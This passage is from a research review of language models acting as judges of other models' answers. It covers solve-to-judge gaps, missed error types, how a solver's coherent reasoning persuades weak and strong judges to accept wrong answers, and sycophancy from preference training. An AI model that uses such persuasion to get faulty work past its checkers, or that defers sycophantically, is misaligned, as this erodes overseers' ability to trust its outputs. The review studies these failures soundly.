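On medium problems, where 40 to 50 percent of answers were right, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, where 10 to 30 percent were right, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, and better solvers gained little. On the easier of these hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70 percent. Zhou and colleagues argue that no model solved these problems well enough to judge them reliably. That seems incomplete, since a 20-point advantage in solving should help at least a little if judges were using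 their own solutions.

The formula gives another reason to doubt that judges use their own answers consistently. On the medium mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80 percent and had a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent. If it had compared its own answers with the solver's, it should have scored at least 80 percent, even if all its wrong answers had matched the solver's. The calculation is rough because it treats all problems in the group alike, but it suggests that the explanations led the judge to some wrong verdicts it would otherwise have avoided.

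On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their scores as judges differed by about 10 points. *S2J* (2025) calls the difference between a model's solving and judging abilities the "solve-to-judge gap". A small model can therefore score high on school mathematics without being a good judge of it.

These are correlations across 15 models, many from the same few families, and better solvers also differ from worse ones in other ways. The evidence for the effects of problem difficulty and solver strength is stronger. They held for a 235-billion-parameter judge, for Qwen2.5-72B under a prompt that told it to solve the problem first, and for two judges that reason at length before answering, though these two caught more errors on easier problems, which the others hadn't done consistently.

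### A 7-billion-parameter judge against GPT-4o

If a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to solve the problems, a large judge should perform well enough to justify its higher price. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o to filter the same answers, then averaging the verifier gain across problems.

The small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, came close to GPT-4o on the easiest problems, on the hardest, and on answers from strong solvers, but neither judge helped much in these cases, with gains of about 10 points at most. The easy problems had few errors to remove. On the hardest, GPT-4o couldn't judge well either, and both judges missed most of the errors strong solvers made. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest solver, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than GPT-4o, though both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy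 because it accepted more right answers.

GPT-4o was clearly the better judge on problems that were hard but not the hardest. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing both judges on some problems with known answers and paying for the larger one only if its balanced accuracy is clearly higher. That saves money, but a small difference could also mean that neither judge is worth using, so it makes sense to check the verifier gain too.

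### Is checking easier than solving?

This seems to conflict with the common claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The claim is true for some problems. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, extends the claim to reasoning in general, because a solver has to discover a chain of deductions that leads to the answer, while a judge only has to check that a given chain is valid.

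A judge shown a chain of deductions must still understand each one and notice whether the chain answers the question, so being shown the chain helps less than it might seem. Even in theory, checking is not always easier than solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that solving gets easier as the number of right answers grows. For example, a solver asked for any two networks with different structures can draw two with different numbers of connections. A judge may be given two with the same number, and then has to work out whether they are the same network drawn differently.

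In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the claim in hard mathematics. They had three frontier models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write 200 solutions to 80 olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error or depended on an earlier error. They marked 58 percent of the steps right. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judges may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check.

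But a judge can match the solver's accuracy without checking anything. If it approves every step, it is correct about exactly the steps the solver got right. To do better, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The table shows how some judges did on all 200 solutions. The last column is calculated from the other two and the numbers of right and wrong steps.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Steps judged correctly |
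|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.3% | 32.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% | 62.6% |
| *Approving every step* | 100% | 0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 13.2% | 54.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B would have done better by approving everything. Qwen3-8B rejected wrong steps five times as often as right ones, though it still missed most of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, so an 8-billion-parameter model could presumably write very few of these proofs. Qwen3-8B therefore has some ability to check proofs it probably couldn't write. It also caught more than twice as many errors as Qwen2.5-72B, so size doesn't explain the difference between these judges. The Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering,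 which may be part of the reason.

The weak judges here approve nearly everything, whereas those in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected many right answers to hard problems. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of answers. When the answer is a number, a judge can always produce its own and compare the two, so it may reject a right answer because its own is wrong. It can't compare proofs that way, so a judge without a solution can only assess whether the proof seems plausible. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter judge, approved a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input.

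Small models can also fail at simple checks. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four sudoku, where a judge only has to confirm that no number repeats in any row, column or block. Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from filtering their own solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter version improved by 17 points from 8.8 percent accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contains plenty of mathematics checking but little sudoku checking. The test was hard on the smaller models because they solved about 2 percent of the puzzles or fewer, which left them few correct solutions to pick out. None of the models had been through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

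Even a very small model can be trained to check answers it can't produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones accurately but couldn't produce a single valid route.

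Facts involve no procedure to learn, and the evidence on them looks contradictory. Song and colleagues found that filtering improved accuracy on trivia questions by less than one point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could recognise the facts before they could recall them. These results are compatible if recognition helps only while a fact is half learned. The studies also differed in that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues used the models' own, which the models had already assigned enough probability to generate.

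Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers when asked, but as judges they accepted the old ones too. So even a model that reliably produces the right answer can approve a wrong one if it never learned that the two are incompatible.

Checking is easier than solving when there is a short procedure for checking and the judge has learned it. Adding up the rolls to catch the baker's slip is one such procedure, but catching the misreading depends on reading the question correctly.

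## Which errors get past a small checker

Whether a judge catches an error depends partly on what the judge must do to notice it. It may have to redo a calculation, reread the question, compare a step with earlier ones, or realise that something is missing. The example of the baker's rolls can illustrate all four.

| What the judge has to do | Faulty solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a line | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 336 = 280; 336 − 280 = 66 | 66 |
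| Compare the answer with the question | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 336 = 280 | 280 |
| Check that a step follows from earlier ones | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 48 = 40; 336 − 40 = 296 | 296 |
| Notice that something is missing | 48 × 7 = 336; so 56 are left | 56 |

The first two solutions contain the slip and the misreading from before. All the arithmetic in the third is right, but the second line takes five sixths of one day's rolls instead of the whole week's. The fourth reaches the right answer and contains no false statement, but doesn't show where 56 comes from.

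These kinds overlap. The solution that ends on 280 is the correct solution without its last line, so a judge could also catch it by detecting the missing subtraction. But it would have to read the question to determine that a subtraction was needed.

### Arithmetic slips

Small models seem to have trouble catching slips, even though these ought to be the easiest errors to catch, since the judge only has to redo one line. An early sign of this came from *Feedback or Autonomy*, a 2024 student project at Stanford University. Fronsdal had Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, judge solutions by DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model of the same size that is better at math. Fronsdal then read 120 of the judge's responses and sorted the errors by hand. "Reasoning" errors included wrong formulas, wrong plans and miscopied numbers, while "calculation" errors included missing signs, bad algebra and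 wrong sums. The judge caught 65 percent of the reasoning errors but only 30 or 35 percent of the calculation errors (the paper gives both figures).

When a solution was right, the judge reported a calculation error 40 percent of the time. It was therefore at least as likely to report a false calculation error as to find a real one. Telling it to double-check the calculations didn't help. Fronsdal admits that the sorting was somewhat subjective, and the sample was small. In separate tests, the judge's confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong solutions, so even the 65 percent may overstate the judge's ability.

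Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, tested more models by introducing errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems. They used fixed rules, such as swapping numbers or deleting a step. Each model had to say whether the reasoning was correct, repair it if necessary and give a final answer, without seeing the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of solutions judged correctly for 93 GSM8K problems, each damaged in six ways. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is a large model included for comparison.

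| | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers swapped | 60 | 53 | 68 | 92 |
| Numbers replaced at random | 52 | 45 | 82 | 96 |
| Operations swapped | 58 | 34 | 63 | 93 |
| Step deleted | 42 | 36 | 62 | 87 |
| Steps reordered | 72 | 45 | 76 | 84 |
| Unrelated step inserted | 82 | 62 | 98 | 67 |
| *Undamaged solution* | 85 | 95 | 77 | 69 |

Singh and colleagues label these figures F1 scores. However, treating them as plain shares, unlike treating them as F1 scores, reproduces the paper's overall F1 scores for all four models to within about 0.01.

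Some of the damage is crude, such as swapping operations so that a solution includes 12 × 4 = 8 and 400 − 8 = 50. Qwen2-7B accepted about two thirds of the solutions with swapped operations. It gave the right final answer to 90 percent of the problems, counting those with damaged and undamaged solutions together, so it may have been able to do the arithmetic. But it could also have copied the answer, because the damage often left the correct result in place.

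GPT-4o's advantage over the small models was greatest on damaged arithmetic and deleted steps. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B were better than GPT-4o at noticing an unrelated step, which requires no calculation. They also accepted more of the undamaged solutions, so they weren't just rejecting more of everything. With only 93 solutions of each kind, differences of a few points mean little, but every small model trailed GPT-4o by at least 30 points on swapped operations.

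Llama 2 7B accepted all the undamaged solutions and at least 91 percent of each kind of damaged solution, so its results can't show which errors are harder to catch. Fronsdal's prompts, some of which asked the same model to look for mistakes, led it to complain about many correct solutions. The errors a judge appears to miss can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### Steps that don't follow

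The multiplication in 5/6 × 48 = 40 is correct, so redoing it won't reveal the mistake. A judge has to check the step against the previous line, which gave the week's total as 336, to detect that the solution has wrongly gone back to 48. The most detailed evidence on this kind of error comes from large models.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started with 450 competition-problem solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each so that it contradicted the earlier steps but still sounded plausible. Three large judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, then read the solution up to and including that step and judged whether the step followed from the earlier ones. They rejected 83 to 95 percent of the rewritten steps and 10 to 30 percent of the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also wrongly rejected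 the most original steps.

The judges did much worse when they had to find the bad step in a complete solution. They reported an error in 88 to 94 percent of the altered solutions but picked the right step in only 56 to 68 percent. They also reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of the unaltered solutions. Being told which step to check evidently makes the task much easier.

The researchers broke down o4-mini's single-step results by how the step had changed. It caught 93 percent of the changes to a number and 95 percent of the changes to an operation, but 81 percent of the changes that reworded a moderate part of the step. The last figure is based on only 37 steps, of which it missed seven. The steps it caught also contained more mathematical symbols on average than the steps it missed. This fits the idea that a judge can check a calculation more easily than a claim in ordinary words. But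 the small models in Singh and colleagues' experiment were poor even at the calculations, so we can't assume they share o4-mini's strengths.

Mittal and Arike also read what o4-mini wrote before its verdicts. When it caught an altered step, it used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context". When it accepted an altered step, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". They take this as a sign that it accepted steps because they sounded plausible, without checking them properly.

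That may be true, but the wording is weak evidence for it. A judge that accepts a step will naturally write that the step follows, whether or not it has checked. It would be better to compare the text for altered steps that the judge wrongly accepted with the text for original steps that it rightly accepted. If the two read alike, readers can't use the wording to tell which approvals are mistaken. The analysis also covers only one large model, which wrongly accepted about 36 steps.

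The steps themselves may be more informative than the judge's comments on them. The faulty steps that o4-mini accepted were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while the ones it caught were more likely to contain fractions, roots and other things that can be compared with earlier lines.

### Missing steps

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept any solution that ends on the right one, however bad the working. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset to expose this habit. It has 1,001 solutions whose final answers match the original correct ones but whose reasoning is faulty in one of four ways:

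- The question lacks a fact that the solution uses.
- The solution lacks an essential step.
- The steps are in a random order.
- The reasoning is circular, for example because it defends the answer by assuming it.

The main results again come from large models. Nine of them rejected between 25 percent (OpenAI's o1) and 83 percent (Claude Fable 5) of these solutions, and all nine did poorly when a step was missing. On a separate set with both wrong reasoning and wrong answers, every model rejected at least 97 percent. Longer reasoning does not guarantee that a model will catch these errors, since o1 reasons at length before answering and still rejected the fewest. It also scored lower than GPT-4o at detecting errors planted in Singh and colleagues' GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.85.

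One of the missing steps comes from a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The faulty solution states that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then gives the answer as 25, without showing the subtraction of the last 15. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but gave it full marks on the assumption that the student must have used the number "internally".

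Sun and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that included two small models. They took faulty solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The instructions told the models to reject faulty reasoning even if the answer was right. After the edit, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, changed its verdict in 80.5 percent of cases, and Qwen3-4B did so in 50.5 percent. Qwen3-235B did so in 87.3 percent, so the weakness isn't specific to small models.

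Changing the answer also adds a new error, because the last line no longer agrees with the reasoning before it. A judge that checked every step would therefore also have a reason to reject the new version. The experiment shows that the models noticed a wrong answer more readily than a gap in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that they looked only at the answer.

The clearest figures for a small judge come from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution. It rejected 91 percent of the circular solutions but only 49 percent of those with a missing step. It also rejected about 21 percent of sound solutions, so the 49 percent overstates how well it detects missing steps. Across all four kinds of fault, it rejected 68 percent of the faulty solutions, more than a 72-billion-parameter model of the same type did. But the larger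 model accepted more of the sound solutions, so the smaller model's higher rejection rate may come partly from being stricter.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a model may judge each step too much on its own. A true step can get a high score even when the step that should lead to it is missing. Scoring every step then doesn't protect against omissions, because only the steps that are present get scores.

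People may disagree about whether a gap counts as an error. Sun and colleagues had 195 people mark solutions to school word problems. They judged 74.5 percent of the faulty solutions correctly overall, but their accuracy on missing steps was close to chance. People and models had the same marking scheme, which mentions "logical leaps", but none of its six worked examples gets a low mark for a missing step. A teacher might let Henry's 25 miles pass. Singh and colleagues themselves say that deleting or reordering steps doesn't introduce an explicit reasoning error. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a more generous standard.

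Mittal and Arike asked their three large judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4 instead of answering yes or no. The judges still gave average ratings of 2.9 to 3.3 when 70 percent of the steps in the middle of a solution were missing. GPT-4.1 gave about 3.0 when it couldn't see the deleted steps and 2.2 when it could, though it isn't an independent standard because it was also one of the judges. Even a strong model can apparently miss large gaps in a coherent solution.

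### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Researchers planted the faults in those solutions, but small models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning on their own. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15 percent of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2. The product is 16, but the model makes a second error and gets 12, which is the right answer.

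Advani collected 10,734 step-by-step answers from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on mathematics, science and questions that require several facts. Between 50 and 69 percent of each model's right answers had reasoning that counted as flawed. On GSM8K the range was 44 to 63 percent. If these figures are accurate, a judge that checks only final answers and a judge that checks reasoning should disagree about roughly half of a small model's right answers.

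The figures depend heavily on the labels, which three language models assigned. The models scored each step 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and an answer counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. Whether one wrong step is enough therefore depends on the number of steps. In a three-step solution, the same length as the correct one for the baker's rolls, one wrong step brings the average down to 0.67. In a five-step solution it brings the average to exactly 0.8, so the answer doesn't count as flawed.

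On a sample of 500 steps, the three judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. Mittal and Arike's judges wrongly rejected at least 10 percent of sound steps. If a judge wrongly rejected 10 percent of sound steps and its mistakes were independent, it would mark at least one step wrong in 27 percent of sound three-step solutions. A majority vote among three judges should reduce this, but it is unclear by how much. The paper's appendix also names different judges from the main text and describes yes-or-no scoring. The true share of right answers with flawed reasoning could therefore be well below half.

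Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. Without special prompting, 60 percent were calculation errors, 25 percent were fabricated information and 14 percent were invalid inferences. The calculation category includes misapplied facts, but wrong calculations still seem to be common in what small models write, and the small judges in Singh and colleagues' experiment missed many of them.

### Misread questions

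None of these datasets scores misread questions separately. Fronsdal's "reasoning" category mixes wrong plans with miscopied numbers, and Advani's categories don't distinguish misreading. Sun and colleagues allowed misreading as an error in their wrong-answer solutions but report a single result for the whole set. It is unclear from this evidence whether a small judge is more likely to accept 280 rolls than 66.

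The closest test is probably the second half of Singh and colleagues' dataset, which contains real mistakes by other models. In one problem, Gerald spends $100 a month on baseball supplies during a four-month season. He earns the money in the other eight months by doing chores at $10 each, and the task is to find how many chores he must average in each of those months. The answer is 5. Phi-3-mini and Mixtral-8x7B, a 45-billion-parameter model, both divided $400 by $10 and answered 40. Their arithmetic is right, but 40 is the number of chores for the whole year, so they answered a different question, as with the 280 rolls.

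On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B rejected only 13 percent of the 300 solutions with genuine mistakes, compared with an average of 46 percent of those with planted mistakes. The corresponding figures were 68 and 75 percent for Llama-3-8B, and 73 and 87 percent for GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues conclude instead that models detect genuine mistakes more easily, but they base this on F1 scores averaged over five datasets. For planted mistakes, those scores also count false alarms on correct solutions, whereas the set of genuine mistakes includes no correct solutions.

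A likely reason for the difference on GSM8K is that planted errors usually leave a visibly false line, whereas a genuine mistake can consist of true lines that answer the wrong question. But the 300 solutions also contain other mistakes, and the researchers don't give results by type of mistake, so misread questions may explain only part of the difference.

Sun and colleagues' questions with a missing fact also require the judge to refer back to the question. If the baker's question didn't say how many days he worked, "48 × 7" would look reasonable to anyone who read only the solution. But these questions test whether the judge detects an invented fact, and a judge could do that well and still miss the word "left".

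A direct test could keep the solution the same and change the question. The working that ends on 280 is right if the question asks how many rolls the baker sold, and wrong if it asks how many are left. A judge that accepts it both times hasn't taken account of the change from "sold" to "left". If its verdicts differ, the solution's style and arithmetic can't be the reason, because they are the same in both cases.

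### When the judge has the correct answer

Compact models agree with human markers much more often when they can see the answer key. In one test, language models rather than students wrote 18,000 worked answers to college algebra questions, and 44 percent of the answers were right. GPT-4.1-nano agreed with human markers 92 percent of the time, GPT-4.1-mini 94 percent and the larger GPT-4o 91 percent. On one question, human markers accepted 17 percent of the answers, GPT-4.1-nano 20 percent and GPT-4o 44 percent. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so even the compact ones may have more than 14 billion parameters.

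The prompt contained the worked answer and the correct answer, but not the question. The judge therefore couldn't check whether the question had been misread. It didn't need to, because its only task was to find the final answer and check whether it was equivalent to the correct one. Such a judge should accept the baker's solution that jumps from 336 to 56, since a missing step doesn't change the final answer.

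## Why a supplied line of reasoning wins agreement

A judge without an answer key usually sees the solver's working along with the answer. The working can help by showing the judge where to look for an error. But if the judge can't solve the problem itself, the working is also an argument for the answer, and the judge has no solution of its own to compare it with.

Tu and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by having models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Their GSM8K results, in which Qwen3-8B accepted far more wrong answers when shown the reasoning, are part of a much larger study. The solvers were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Ten models judged the answers on four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics, though the results don't cover every combination. The judges had to give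 their verdicts without first writing out any reasoning of their own.

Tu and colleagues call GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 "strong" judges and the other seven "weak". The weak judges include Llama-3.1-70B and three models with 32 billion parameters, so "weak" doesn't mean small. Only three of the ten judges have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### The same answers, with and without reasoning

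The effect is clearest on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, because most of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B got only 23.2 percent of the 500 questions right, but it accepted 57.8 percent of its answers when judging them without the reasoning and 88.0 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43.0 to 18.8 percent when the reasoning was included. The table gives separate rates for right and wrong answers, calculated from the paper's percentages.

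| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
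| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the reasoning turned a correct rejection into a wrong acceptance on 34 percent of all questions. The model became more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with its sensitivity, d′, falling from about 1.0 to 0.65.

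The supplied reasoning seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, and Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that becomes stricter will agree with the truth more often. Claude also began rejecting nearly half of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 81 to 74 percent. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell by about 2 points, and only DeepSeek-V3.1's rose, by less than 3 points.

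Doubts in the solver's reasoning might explain some of this suspicion. In one example, Qwen3-8B answers that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, but the recorded answer is 1957. In its reasoning, it writes that some sources give 1957 and repeatedly writes that it needs to make sure. A judge told to reply "certain" only if it is sure could reasonably withhold that reply after reading this.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 26.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Adding the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate as a judge from 53.4 to 78.0 percent and lowered GPT-4o's from 36.6 to 28.2 percent. The row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to be a misprint and is unusable, because its acceptance rates are identical to Llama-3.1-8B's and its shares of correct verdicts and wrongful acceptances add up to more than 100 percent.

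The strong judges lost most of their resistance when the reasoning came from a better solver. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4 percent of the Natural Questions right. Adding its reasoning to its wrong answers raised the share that GPT-4o accepted from 17 to 87 percent. The share rose from 12 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23 to 91 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Good enough reasoning can therefore persuade a large judge almost as easily as a small one.

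### Mathematics with equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Most of Qwen3-8B's answers to the competition problems in the MATH dataset were right, so a lenient judge would score well even if it was poor at spotting wrong answers. Tu and colleagues therefore also made a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers. On this set, the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct equals its balanced accuracy.

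| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 of 70 | 59 of 70 | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 70 | 49 of 70 | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 70 | 61 of 70 | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 70 | 6 of 70 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 of 70 | 61 of 70 | 58.6% | 56.4% |
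| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Both Qwen3 judges did much worse when shown the reasoning. Qwen3-14B caught 46 of the 70 errors without it and only 9 with it. Before it was shown the reasoning, Qwen3-14B was a better judge than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues divide models into weak and strong by size and factual question answering, so that division doesn't hold for mathematics.

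Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It improved by more than 10 points, mainly because it rejected 14 right answers without the reasoning and only 2 with it. GPT-4o's 95.7 percent is surprisingly high, given that it judged answers to competition problems without any working. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, since the MATH dataset dates from 2021.

### What makes the reasoning persuasive

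Tu and colleagues think that reasoning misleads weak judges because it can stay coherent after an early mistake. When Qwen3-8B is asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, it first places the song on the wrong album. It then describes a fan called Amanda Kessel who was supposedly at the shoot, and gives her as the answer. The recorded answer is Lisa Stelly. Each claim about Kessel fits the one before, but none is evidence for the others, so to a judge that can't answer the question itself, they show only that the solver can produce a consistent story.

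To test the effect of coherence, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They used a different selection of Natural Questions, on which 44.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.0 percent of the answers without the reasoning and 91.0 percent with it. Putting the irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning lowered the rate to 61.0 percent, slightly below the rate without any reasoning. Putting them at the end lowered it only to 86.0 percent.

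The researchers then made some or all of the inserted sentences false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. When these sentences came at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted between 47.6 and 58.8 percent of the answers. None of these changes had much effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which always accepted at least 87 percent.

The lower acceptance rates don't mean the judges became more accurate. GPT-4o's rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent when the true sentences came first, so it must have rejected more than half of the right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate was only 1 percent. Facts about the Earth's orbit have no bearing on who appears in a music video, so the judges were reacting to how coherent the text was. Coherence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, though a judge that has no information about the subject may have little else to base a verdict on.

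### Checking the answer against the solver's reading of the task

Because these judges gave immediate verdicts, their output doesn't show how they went wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had judges write out their checks. It paired five judges with stronger solvers on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study mainly tests debate as a remedy, but some judges saw only the answer, or the answer with the solver's defence of it.

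Elasky and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus, to classify the mistakes in the verdicts. They call one common mistake *frame inheritance*. The judge accepts the solver's account of the task, such as the rule it proposes, and checks the answer against that account instead of the task itself. Even a careful check will then pass an answer that applies the wrong rule consistently.

In one puzzle, the solver claimed that the finished grid consists of four blocks, each a copy or a mirror image of the original. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, checked several rows against this rule, marked them as matching and accepted the answer. The grid was wrong in 165 cells. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on that example.

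In the same way, a judge can approve the answer based on the misreading of the baker's problem once it accepts that the task is to find five sixths of 336.

On the grid puzzles, 89 to 100 percent of wrongful acceptances involved frame inheritance, but the judges were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, which are not small models (14 billion parameters or fewer). On the programming problems, the share for Qwen3.5-35B was 9 to 51 percent, depending on what it was shown.

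The only small judge was Qwen3-4B, which worked on programming problems. Its wrongful acceptances, like those of the larger gpt-oss-20B, came mostly from shortcuts, typically restating the solver's claims as if that were a check. The AI model that reviewed the judgments also classed 30 to 75 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. So frame inheritance may be mainly a fault of judges that do check, while small judges often don't check at all. But no judge worked on both kinds of task, so the difference could also come from the tasks. A single AI reviewer made these classifications with no human check, and Elasky and colleagues warn that the exact rates are uncertain.

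The effect of the solver's defence doesn't depend on these labels. Reading a defence can make a judge more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. When Qwen3-4B read the defence as well as the answer, 126 of its 989 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance and 70 changed the other way. Its error rate fell by 2 percentage points because some of the new acceptances were correct. The effect was larger for Claude Opus 4.5 on the grid puzzles. Its wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0 to 27.7 percent of all verdicts, and its wrongful rejections fell from 21.0 to 2.5 percent.

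### Sycophancy and its origin in training

Sycophancy requires someone whose belief or preference the model defers to. The usual explanation is preference training, a late stage in making a chat assistant. People choose the better of two responses, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the ones they chose. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traced sycophancy to such preference data.

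Removing a few bad examples from the data probably won't solve the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on random samples of a preference dataset. The models needed at least 75,000 examples to become as sycophantic as they did with the full dataset, but the researchers could discard over 70 percent of the data without reducing sycophancy. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the method itself, but a slight preference for agreement in most of the examples would produce much the same result.

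*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to mathematics. The researchers tested how models grade solutions that include images and how they respond to "fake tasks", which are problems that contradict themselves. GPT-5.2, a large commercial model, behaved sycophantically on 36 percent of the fake tasks, and on 70 percent of those it was competent enough to handle. Additional preference training made such failures more common.

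That result links preference training to accepting a false premise, even though the premise comes from the problem and not from a user's stated opinion. Inability to solve a problem also makes this failure more likely but doesn't fully explain it. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which asks models to prove false statements, models accepted false premises more often when they couldn't solve the original version of the problem, but they sometimes accepted them even when they could.

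### When deference means rejecting correct work

Sycophancy and acceptance bias both lead a judge to accept 280 when a user says "I'm fairly sure it's 280". A test can separate them only if the user doubts the solution. The table shows how a judge that can solve the problem would respond if it had only one of these tendencies.

| What the judge sees | Acceptance bias alone | Sycophancy alone |
|---|---|---|
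| 280, and nobody gives an opinion | Accepts | Rejects |
| 280, and the user is sure it is right | Accepts | Accepts |
| 56, and the user is sure it is wrong | Accepts | Rejects |

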